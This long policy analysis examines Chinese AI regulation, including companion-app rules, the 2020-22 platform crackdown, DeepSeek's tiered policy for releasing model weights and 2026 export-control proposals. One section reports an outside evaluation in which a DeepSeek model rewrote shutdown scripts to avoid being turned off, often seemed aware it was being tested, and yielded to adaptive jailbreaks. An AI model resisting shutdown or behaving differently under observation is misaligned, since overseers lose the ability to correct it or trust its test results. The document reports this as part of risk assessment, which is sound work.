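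The rule covers services that provide sustained emotional interaction by imitating a person. Some of its provisions, such as a ban on material that endangers state security, resemble older content law. But providers must also avoid flattering users excessively, making them dependent or damaging their relationships with real people. After two hours of continuous use, they must remind users to take a break, and they must let users leave without trying to draw them back in. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

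The security assessment is the requirement closest to state control of AI development. Providers need one at launch and again as their audience grows. It covers eight areas, including training data, the makeup of the audience and protection for children and the elderly. App stores must also check services. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, providers may not train models on sensitive personal data from companion conversations. This rule restricts how labs train models, but only by excluding certain data.

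The regulators gave up several demands between the draft and the final version. According to Concordia AI, the draft covered all "human-like" AI, while the final rule exempts tools such as tutoring bots and work assistants. The draft required a human employee to take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal. Providers now have to intervene, offer help and notify a guardian or emergency contact, which is much cheaper for a service with millions of users. The regulators also added childcare to the uses they encourage, and put the word "promotion" in the title of a chapter that had been only about regulation. But they became stricter about children, requiring parental consent for users under 14 and separate modes for different ages.

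Even the softened rule led three large companies to drop their AI companions. Alibaba closed the companion feature in its Qianwen app on the day the rule took effect. ByteDance announced the end of the feature in Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users, and gave people three months to move their data to another of its apps. Tencent had closed its service two weeks earlier. The largest possible fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial sum for any of them, so the companies were probably more worried about a suspension or conflict with the regulator. They may also have decided that companions were not worth the trouble of separating emotional from ordinary conversation, a distinction the rule leaves vague.

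This rule is aimed at unrest only in a broad sense, since a lonely person who talks to a chatbot all day is less likely than most to join a protest. Roeingh notes that some observers connect the rule to China's falling birth rate, because young people with virtual partners may not look for real ones. But the ban on virtual partners for minors looks more like ordinary child protection, which governments elsewhere are also attempting, than a way to raise births soon. The shutdowns also upset many users, some of whom publicly mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, so a government concerned only with preventing unrest might have left those characters alone.

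### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

Between late 2020 and 2022, Beijing cracked down on the country's largest internet firms, giving a different official reason in each of the main cases.

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran the payment app Alipay, which had about a billion users. It also arranged huge numbers of small loans, mostly with banks' money. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly accused Chinese regulators of stifling innovation and said that banks had a pawnshop mentality. Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering, two days before trading was due to start. The exchange said that changes in regulation might mean Ant no longer met the conditions for listing. New draft rules would have made online lenders put up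 more of their own money.

In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for abusing its dominance. Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival websites.

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, held detailed records of where people travelled. It sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, citing risks to national data security, and soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022, and the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan that July for breaking data laws.

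All these official reasons had some basis. Ant's lending put risk on banks, Alibaba's exclusive deals harmed competitors, and a foreign government might have learned something from Didi's data. But regulators had known about Alibaba's deals for years, and they acted suddenly against Ant just after Ma's speech. The leadership probably also wanted to show company founders who was in charge. Fear of rival power can't explain the whole campaign. In 2021 the government also destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry, whose companies had neither Ant's financial reach nor a founder as prominent as Ma. Carnegie connects the campaign to Xi's "common prosperity" drive against inequality and to the party's concern with political control around its hundredth anniversary.

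During the same period the state acquired "golden shares", small holdings that carry special rights. In April 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing that held licences for some of the group's Chinese apps, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. A fund connected to the CAC took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in early 2023. The terms of golden shares are rarely public, but the known holdings are in businesses that publish news, video and other content, which suggests that officials wanted them mainly to control information. The holdings do not show that the state can decide what Alibaba's or ByteDance's AI researchers train.

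The government got much of what it wanted without owning the companies. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had announced in 2021 that he would step down as chief executive, although he did not attribute the decision to the campaign. But Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, partly because of the campaign and partly because of lockdowns and tensions with the United States.

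### Why the state backed off

In April 2022, with Shanghai under lockdown, the Politburo promised to finish the "rectification" of internet platforms and support their healthy development. Economic growth fell to 3.1% that year, from 8.4% in 2021. Property companies were defaulting, and some local governments could not pay salaries. Didi's app returned in January 2023, and regulators closed the main case against Ant with a fine of about 7 billion yuan that July. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders, which Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also attended.

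Carnegie explains this turn as part of a longer cycle, in which Beijing tightens control of technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. It divides the years since 2017 into four eras:

| Era | China's view of its AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown and algorithm rules |
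| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek | Weak | Both support and new controls |

During the third era, the government began checking new regulations for their effect on the economy and business confidence. The National Development and Reform Commission, which gained influence in those years, promoted these checks.

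Carnegie argues that China's confidence in its AI and its economic growth had always moved together before 2025, so its leaders now face an unfamiliar choice. That argument fits poorly with Carnegie's own first era, when growth was healthy but China still thought it was behind in AI. Policy was permissive then. If that era is a guide, confidence matters more than growth, and we would expect Beijing to be tightening control now. But four eras are too few to establish such a rule. The timing of the 2022 retreat also suggests that the economy caused it, because the Politburo changed course seven months before ChatGPT appeared.

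Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, puts more weight on how the bureaucracy works. In her book *High Wire* (2024), she describes Chinese regulation as a pyramid, with top leaders above agencies and agencies above companies. For long periods the leaders want growth, and agencies leave successful companies alone. Bad news reaches the leaders slowly, so problems accumulate until something alarms them. Agencies then compete to prove their loyalty, using whatever powers they have, and companies have little chance of stopping them in court. The agencies go too far, investors flee and the economy suffers, so the leaders signal them to ease off.

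The two accounts suggest different ways to anticipate a crackdown on AI labs. If Carnegie's is right, the signs to watch are China's growth figures and its standing against American labs. If Zhang's is right, a period of calm is little reassurance, because the leaders may not yet know what is going wrong. An accident at a lab or a founder's careless speech could then set off a campaign even when the economy is weak. Zhang's account fits Ant's case better, since nothing about China's growth changed in the ten days between Ma's speech and the suspension. Carnegie's better explains why the campaign lasted as long as it did and why it ended.

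Both cycles leave some controls in place. The golden shares and the new laws on data security and personal information remained after 2022, and the CAC kept the algorithm register that it later adapted for chatbots. When officials next want to act against a technology company, they will have more tools than they had against Ant.

### Why AI labs may be treated differently

AI companies can strengthen the party's security as well as threaten it. During the crackdown on internet platforms, the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk led the world market for facial recognition, and Hikvision led in computer vision for surveillance. Their products helped the police watch the public. Language models could extend that work because they can identify what a writer meant, including in sarcastic posts that a filter for banned words misses. According to Carnegie, officials already use DeepSeek's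 models for ordinary government tasks, including searching for missing people.

A state that relies on these companies has reason both to keep them healthy and to make sure they obey. It would not want a supplier of police software to take orders from foreign investors or lose its engineers to an American rival. Carnegie reports that officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Ant was treated very differently. The officials were protecting DeepSeek as an asset, although to Liang this may also have felt like supervision.

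The labs' economic importance also gives them some protection. Beijing could close tutoring companies because it thought children and parents would be better off without them, but it expects AI to raise productivity and create new industries. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, by official figures, and far more of the economy will depend on it if the government's plans succeed. A campaign that delayed China's best models by a year would also help the United States, which was less of a concern when regulators cracked down on food delivery and online lending.

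AI labs that publish their models' weights have less power over their users than internet platforms do. Alibaba could hurt a merchant by removing its shop, because the merchant had few other places to sell. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a ministry that fell out with the company could keep running the models it had already downloaded. Open release therefore makes a developer less of a rival to the state. If the best labs stopped publishing their weights, officials would depend on them more and might want tighter control over them.

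Chatbots may also be less able than social media to bring a crowd together, and Carnegie suggests that Beijing eased its rules after 2022 partly for this reason. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one person, while a viral post reaches millions. This comparison works for a single mistake, but less well for a popular assistant that gives everyone the same slanted advice, or for agents that can write messages and organise events for their users.

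By these measures, ByteDance comes closest to the kind of company that worried Beijing in 2020. Its Doubao chatbot has an enormous audience, its video app shapes what much of the country watches, and it has its own frontier models. The state has already disciplined the company, and a state-backed shareholder can name a director at one of its subsidiaries. DeepSeek has a smaller consumer business and a founder who rarely speaks in public, so the party has much less reason to fear its popularity.

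## Do Chinese labs manage severe risks well enough to keep the state out?

A government has more reason to take decisions away from companies when it sees them neglecting a danger than when they handle the danger well or the government cannot see it. China's labs have kept most of their safety work out of public view, but on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published rules for when it will hold back a model's weights. The rules go further than any binding Chinese requirement on severe risks, but DeepSeek enforces them itself, and how strict they are depends partly on what its competitors release.

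### What the labs disclose

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese developers: the six frontier labs plus Tencent, Baidu and StepFun. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of those models. Only nine of the 31 results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models.

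These figures do not show how much testing the labs do, because a company can test a model without publishing the results. The count also goes back to 2021, when models could do much less harm, and a published safety result may be about offensive language rather than weapons. But the labs have published so little that an outsider who downloads one of their models can rarely check whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities.

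At least one lab, DeepSeek, has reportedly evaluated the frontier risks of its models in private. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao, September 2025) relays this from a South China Morning Post report citing unnamed sources. DeepSeek did not comment. Chang and Hsiao suggest that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep such findings confidential. If so, the state is partly responsible for the lack of disclosure that makes its labs look careless.

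Officials probably know more than the public about how Chinese models perform on safety tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, MIIT, tests Chinese models regularly. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. ChinAI also reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks. Most of the published results are anonymous, but the testers presumably know which company made the worst model. MIIT is also helping to build a common safety benchmark, which Chinese authorities began work on in 2026 and which would make it easier for officials to compare the labs.

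### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 程 (2026) explains in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the policy applies to both ways the company releases models: as a hosted service, where the model stays on DeepSeek's servers and people use it through a website or an API, and by publishing the weights. DeepSeek will assess the two separately, so approval to host a model does not extend to publishing its weights.

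They are separated because a hosted model's guardrails, such as the filters on the company's servers, do not come with a download. Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will therefore test it without these guardrails, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

In each of the four areas, the evaluators must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's tendencies matter most for loss of control, because a model that can deceive its operators but shows no inclination to do so is a different problem from one that deceives them regularly.

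DeepSeek then puts the model into a tier in each area by comparing it with other companies' models:

| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
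| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, the company estimates how much risk would remain after its safeguards and how far that is from the line. For L2 models, it must also consider a staged release and prefer safeguards that still work after someone has downloaded the weights. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that it can pause, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

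The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The company also promises to separate the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release. This is a useful precaution, but everyone involved works for DeepSeek. The committee includes people whose job is to release products, and Liang Wenfeng, who owns four-fifths of the company, could presumably overrule or replace any of them.

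Outsiders will be able to check some of this. With each release, DeepSeek will publish a model card, a short document that describes the model, summarises the test results and gives the reasons for the decision. But the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models, and it relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Readers of the model card may therefore not learn how close the decision was.

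### A model that passes for hosting but not for download

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and scores its dangerous abilities from 0 to 100. The scale and all the figures here are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed models | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 65 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 64 | 78 | L2 |
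| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 70 | L1 |

The model's average score is 59.5, slightly below the strongest open-weight model's 61, and an overall ranking would make it look unremarkable. But DeepSeek classifies each area separately, so it would notice that the model is as good at cyberattacks as any model in the world.

Testers then send the model 200 requests for help breaking into a company's network. With the guardrails on, it gives useful help with four. DeepSeek can watch for customers who keep trying and close their accounts, so the committee judges the remaining risk acceptable for the hosted service. Without the guardrails, the model helps with 130, and anyone who downloaded the weights would have that version. The red-line analysis shows no safety margin for releasing the weights, so DeepSeek puts the model online but keeps the weights in the company.

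Under most earlier Chinese practice, this would have been one decision about one product. DeepSeek's approach is better suited to severe risks because it accounts for the possibility that the same model is acceptably safe in one form and dangerous in another.

### A threshold that moves with competitors

Suppose that, six months later, another company publishes a model that scores 84 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's model still scores 82, but its level in that area drops from L3 to L1. DeepSeek could then publish the weights without a red-line analysis of the cyber risk, although the model is as capable of helping an attacker as before.

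A reasonable argument for this is that if criminals can already download a stronger model, releasing one more adds little to what they can do, while withholding it deprives legitimate users of some benefit. DeepSeek says it will estimate both a release's marginal contribution to risk, meaning how much it adds to what is already available, and the cumulative contribution, which should catch cases where many small additions become a large danger.

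The least careful developer sets the limit for everyone who reasons this way. If a competitor publishes a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, DeepSeek can place a slightly weaker one in L1, where the rules do not require a red-line analysis. The ordinary safety assessment might still stop it, but the check designed for extreme danger would no longer apply, just when the danger had become real. A government that feared catastrophe would have good reason to dislike this arrangement, since foreign companies could loosen a Chinese lab's safety limits by recklessly releasing a dangerous model.

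The comparison also means the top tier may rarely apply. A lab that stays a little behind the best closed models in every risk area will never have an L3 model, however powerful its models become. DeepSeek seems to have been in this position when it published the policy.

### What outside testers have found

DeepSeek had commissioned an outside evaluation of one of its models, V4 Pro 0813, from Concordia AI, which released the results a week before the policy. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and best open-weight models in all five areas tested (Concordia AI counts chemical and biological risks separately). DeepSeek would therefore probably have put the model in L1 in every area.

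The model could help users find and exploit weaknesses in software, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology tests and might help with tasks such as working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. To avoid being turned off, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

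Concordia AI advises caution about such results because the model often showed signs of knowing that it was in a test, including in the shutdown experiments. It may behave differently when it believes the situation is real, and the rate could then be higher or lower. But the results also show that a tier based on relative capability is a poor guide to behaviour, since a model could be weaker than its competitors in every area and still resist being shut down.

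The testers also attacked the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and adapted these prompts as they went. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. With guardrails, the scores recovered by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. A difference that large supports DeepSeek's decision to test without guardrails.

DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and did not let the company revise or veto the findings. The unflattering results suggest that this independence was real. However, Concordia AI could only use the model through an API, so it could not check the rest of the system. The evaluation also appeared more than three months after the date in the model's name. If 0813 stands for a release on 13 August, customers were able to use the model for all that time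 without seeing the results.

Concordia AI also helped to write the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest thing China has to a shared rulebook for labs on these risks. It published the first version in 2025 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The framework analyses a risk by where people deploy a model, who or what might use it to cause harm, and which abilities would make that harm possible. DeepSeek's policy draws on the red-line categories in version 2.0, so the organisation that tested DeepSeek's model had also helped to write the standards the company uses. This overlap is probably hard to avoid in a country with few independent experts on the subject, but a regulator might also want an assessment from another organisation.

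Concordia AI runs a public monitor that tracks the risks of frontier models from many companies. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a new version of the monitor in July, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise could come from changes to the monitor, but the trend would disappoint a government that was relying on the labs to keep risks down.

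Other labs have taken smaller steps. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In a staged release, a developer limits access at first and widens it later, which gives it time to find problems while it can still fix them. For an open-weight model, that means publishing the weights last. Staged release is weaker evidence of concern about severe risks than a written rule against publishing, because it can also serve commercial purposes, such as selling access to a model before giving it away. In October, the newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot's Kimi had new curbs on helping with cyberattacks.

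### Promises that became rules

Chinese labs had already made promises about severe risks in December 2024, when DeepSeek and 16 other companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that these closely resembled the commitments that mostly Western companies had made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul.

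Both groups promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models could do, and to make people inside the company responsible for safety. The Chinese version had more on data security and a line on open-source projects, but it lacked Seoul's central promise to define red lines and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed them. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI. Two years later, DeepSeek's 2026 policy included both red lines and planned responses to crossing them.

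The Chinese commitments were officially a form of self-regulation, but the state was involved. CAICT announced them, and an industry alliance guided by MIIT led the work. Singer points out that the same alliance had produced recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these became a foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

That history supports the view that voluntary practice in China is often a trial run for regulation. Officials encourage companies to try something, learn which parts work, and then make those parts compulsory. DeepSeek's tiers would suit this purpose well, because a regulator could keep the tests and categories and replace the company's committee with its own. That would give Beijing a working procedure for deciding which weights Chinese labs may publish, and an authority over release that it does not yet have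 on safety grounds.

The other view is that the labs are regulating themselves so that the state will not have to. A company that can show officials a sensible procedure has an argument against a stricter one, especially when officials lack the expertise to run it. DeepSeek has an interest in making that argument, because a general ban on publishing powerful models would end its open-weight strategy. It restated its commitment to open weights in the same document, and 刘 describes the framework as a way to manage risks while preserving the value of open source.

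### Did officials prompt DeepSeek's policy?

There is no direct evidence that the state directed DeepSeek's release policy. The accounts by 程, 刘 and TechNode in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) do not mention any ministry or regulator asking for the policy, approving it or receiving the results. However, a company acting on government instructions might not disclose them, so the omission does not rule out state involvement.

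The timing of DeepSeek's policy is suggestive but fits several explanations. It came less than three months after the September warnings from the CAC and TC260, and six weeks after news of the company's state registration for overseas release. However, according to 程, it also came in the same week that OpenAI and Anthropic announced plans to slow down for safety reasons. DeepSeek may have wanted to show that it took the problem seriously too.

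DeepSeek's ethics committee is the clearest sign of Chinese regulation's influence. The April 2026 ethics measures already required the company to have one, and the committee's minimum of seven members matches the minimum in China's 2023 general rules on research ethics. DeepSeek probably had to create the committee anyway and then also gave it the job of approving weight releases. The 2026 measures deal with ethics review in general, so the three tiers appear to be DeepSeek's own idea.

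Europe may have had more influence on the rest. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the gravest dangers of general-purpose models. The EU's 2025 code of practice for their developers specifies four: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek lists the same risks except the radiological and nuclear ones. The code also provides for developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks, and DeepSeek called its document a summary. If the company was writing mainly for European regulators and customers, the policy is weak evidence about pressure from Beijing.

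The most likely explanation is that Chinese rules led DeepSeek to set up a committee, its list of dangers came from foreign rules and Chinese researchers, and its own interest in open weights gave it a reason to write the policy. Officials could still adopt the policy later, whether or not they had a role in creating it.

### Would good self-regulation be enough?

So far, the labs have given too little evidence that they manage severe risks to reassure a government that was seriously worried about catastrophe. One of the six frontier labs has published detailed conditions for releasing weights, but these have not yet required it to forgo a profitable release. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Such a government would want to see a lab withhold a model it could profit from releasing, with outside testers able to confirm the reason.

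Even a perfect safety record would address only one of Beijing's fears. The four risks DeepSeek lists include large-scale manipulation, which overlaps with the party's concern about public opinion, but not unemployment or the growth of a company that might rival the party. DeepSeek's tiers also do little about models that a lab keeps for its own use, because they apply to hosting and publication, though DeepSeek does promise to protect its weights from theft.

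Careful labs could attract more state attention, since officials depend more on a lab that does not release its weights. If DeepSeek withholds an L3 model because it is unusually good at cyberattacks, no other organisation in China will have that model. The intelligence services would want it, and the party might not be comfortable leaving it under the control of a private committee of seven.

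## Are China's curbs on sending models abroad about safety or rivalry?

DeepSeek decides for itself whether a model's weights are safe to publish. But since 16 October 2026 the Chinese government has required companies to register before they transfer certain AI technologies abroad, and it has proposed banning or licensing the export of 23 of them. One is AI that writes malicious code, which suggests a fear of misuse. Most of the others seem to be on the list because they are advanced, which fits rivalry with the United States better than a concern for safety.

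### The alarm over Mythos

Earlier in 2026 the American lab Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. In June the US government ordered the company to keep foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, a model meant for the general public. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to a July Reuters report in The Straits Times. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but at the time of the report only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos.

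Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. ITBear科技资讯's *政企面临AI时代漏洞大爆发，360推出“倚天屠龙”智能体安全体系* (2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, told a conference in June that Mythos was moving cyberattacks from human speed to machine speed and leaving defenders much less time. He has also said that China needs its own Mythos. Zhou had a commercial interest in the warning, since 360 presented AI agents that hunt for software flaws at the same conference, but officials reportedly had much the same worry.

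This fear of a dangerous capability is reasonable, but the danger came from an American model, and keeping Chinese models at home does nothing to stop it. Faster patching might help, and so might a Chinese model comparable to Mythos, which would mean pushing the labs to build more capable systems. Mythos may also have influenced export policy by showing Beijing that the United States was willing to withhold a model from foreigners.

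### The summer meetings

In June and early July the commerce ministry held meetings with leading technology firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The National Development and Reform Commission also attended. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. One source told Reuters they also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

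Penalties for theft could serve either motive, since stolen weights are useful to an American competitor and to a criminal. Limits on funding have much less to do with accidents or misuse. They would stop foreigners from gaining influence over a start-up, a sensitive issue since the Manus affair.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) treats the Manus affair as an important cause of the export proposal. Manus developed its AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. A research institute at Fudan University criticised this kind of move as "bathing" (洗澡式出海), meaning a company washes off its Chinese origins before a foreign sale.

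Legal experts at a May roundtable on open-source AI proposed something closer to a safety rule. They suggested that developers of basic tools should only have to file a notice, that more advanced technology should go through a security review, and that the most sensitive frontier models should be barred from public release or kept for domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing might adopt a tiered system. The October proposal was much gentler on open models than the experts' proposal.

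### What the October draft would control

China's commerce and science ministries jointly published the proposal as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, with 23 in AI, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. It would ban exports of 14 of them and restrict the other 26, which companies could export only with a licence that the authorities could refuse.

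荣 and 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) describe the main AI items:

| Technology | What the draft covers | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | AI that generates and mutates it | Ban |
| Software flaws | AI that helps to find them | Licence |
| Large models, by data | Trained on "core data" | Ban |
| Large models, by data | Trained on "important data" | Licence |
| Large models, by size or rank | At least 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten | Licence |
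| Agents, by performance | For example, coordinating at least 60 agents or using at least 200 outside tools, with set success rates | Licence |
| Agents, by use | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban |
| Chip design | For example, chips made with processes of 14 nanometres or finer | Licence |
| Computing clusters | Technology for connecting and running at least 10,000 accelerator chips | Licence |

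"Core data" is China's highest legal category of data and covers information vital to national security and the economy. "Important data" is the category below it.

A large model needs to meet only one of the three tests of size or rank. Suppose a lab trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them active for each piece of text, on 40 trillion pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each piece, or about 1.4 × 10^25 in total. That is about a seventh of the computing threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its parameter count.

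According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten. The draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so it would barely affect models whose weights are already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would not qualify for the exemption.

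The draft was open for comment until 15 November, so none of these bans or licences applied when the ministries announced them. The registration duty, however, applied immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets a foreign party take control of the company that owns it. The last condition would cover a case like Manus. The ministry can also issue a notice requiring registration in other situations.

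### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the registration needed to open-source and license certain models overseas (第一财经, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). The day before, the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian had announced that both MiniMax and DeepSeek had completed this registration (*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026).

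MiniMax's notice and the ministry's announcement both suggest that the firms registered rather than won discretionary approval, though some English-language accounts, such as *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), made this sound like permission. The ministry mainly wants to know who is exporting the technology, who will receive it and in which country, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. These questions fit a sale better than an open release, which has no single recipient, country or price. The announcement does not require any safety results.

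The speed is also evidence against a serious safety review. The two companies finished within six days of the announcement. Unless officials had started earlier, they could hardly have had experts test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or pathogens in that time.

MiniMax's registration is more important in one respect because it covers models the company had not yet released. The commerce ministry now has some advance notice of what MiniMax plans to publish, which the content rules don't provide.

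### Why a website is not an export

The spokesperson for the commerce ministry said that the main question was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to the interview published by 新华网. When someone in Brazil uses a Chinese model through a website, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answers travel. The draft therefore treats different ways of supplying the same restricted model very differently:

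| How the foreign customer gets the model | What the lab would need |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or API | No export licence |
| From the lab's own cloud servers abroad | A licence that officials can grant automatically |
| By downloading weights the lab publishes | An automatic licence before publication |
| On the customer's own servers abroad | An ordinary licence, if the weights are not public |

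The curbs exempt hosted access, which fits both safety and rivalry as motives. The customer cannot copy the weights, and the company can still supervise the model, cut off people who misuse it and repair its safeguards.

The spokesperson gave some support to supervision as a motive, calling the risk "relatively controllable" when a company deploys a model on its own overseas cloud. But if officials were relying on supervision, they would presumably require companies to do it. The ministry has not made the exemption conditional on measures such as identity checks, records of suspicious use or a duty to report attacks.

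Hosted access also protects technology imperfectly, because a competitor can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Beijing may have left websites and APIs alone simply because they earn Chinese labs money abroad. Yuyuan Tantian assured companies that they could continue business as usual.

The treatment of open weights is harder to explain by either safety or rivalry. A lab would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished model at one foreign bank, but could get an automatic licence to publish the same model worldwide, where the bank's competitors and criminals with enough computing power could also use it. Once the model was published, the exemption for public technology would apply. A government that mainly feared misuse, or one that only wanted to keep technology from Americans, would make publication harder than a single installation.

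Beijing has other reasons to like open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* suggests open models win China goodwill, bring business to its cloud companies and undercut expensive American products. Chinese officials seem willing to accept some technology leakage and some risk of misuse in return for that influence.

### Which clauses suggest a fear of harm?

The ban on malicious-code technology is the best evidence of a safety motive. It targets the technology because of the damage it can do, and the spokesperson specifically warned that "non-state actors" might obtain it. The licence for AI that finds software flaws is similar evidence, although defenders also use such tools to repair their own systems. After the alarm over Mythos, the drafters could be expected to cover hacking.

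Even here, rivalry is part of the explanation. China has good reason to keep its best hacking tools away from American intelligence agencies. The draft covers only exports, so it would not stop a company from selling the same flaw-finding system in China, where a careless buyer could also cause a disaster.

The limits on data mostly concern secrets. A model trained on core data might reveal something about China's power grid or armed forces to a foreigner who probed it. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the size of the model doesn't matter in these cases. This danger to China's national security has little to do with whether the model could escape control or help a novice make a pathogen.

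The thresholds for large models look more like a response to catastrophic risk, since more capable models can generally do more harm. But the United States has used the figure of 10^26 operations in both a 2023 order on safety reporting and a 2025 rule on exports of model weights, so the motive cannot be inferred from the number alone. The top-ten test is better evidence of motive, because a Chinese model would no longer meet it if ten better models appeared elsewhere, even though the model would be as useful to an attacker as before. DeepSeek's release tiers have a similar weakness as a safety measure.

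The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced. This makes more sense for protecting an industrial lead than for safety. Guarding a technology that everyone has does little to preserve a lead, but an old tool for attacking hospitals remains dangerous as long as hospitals run old software, and many do.

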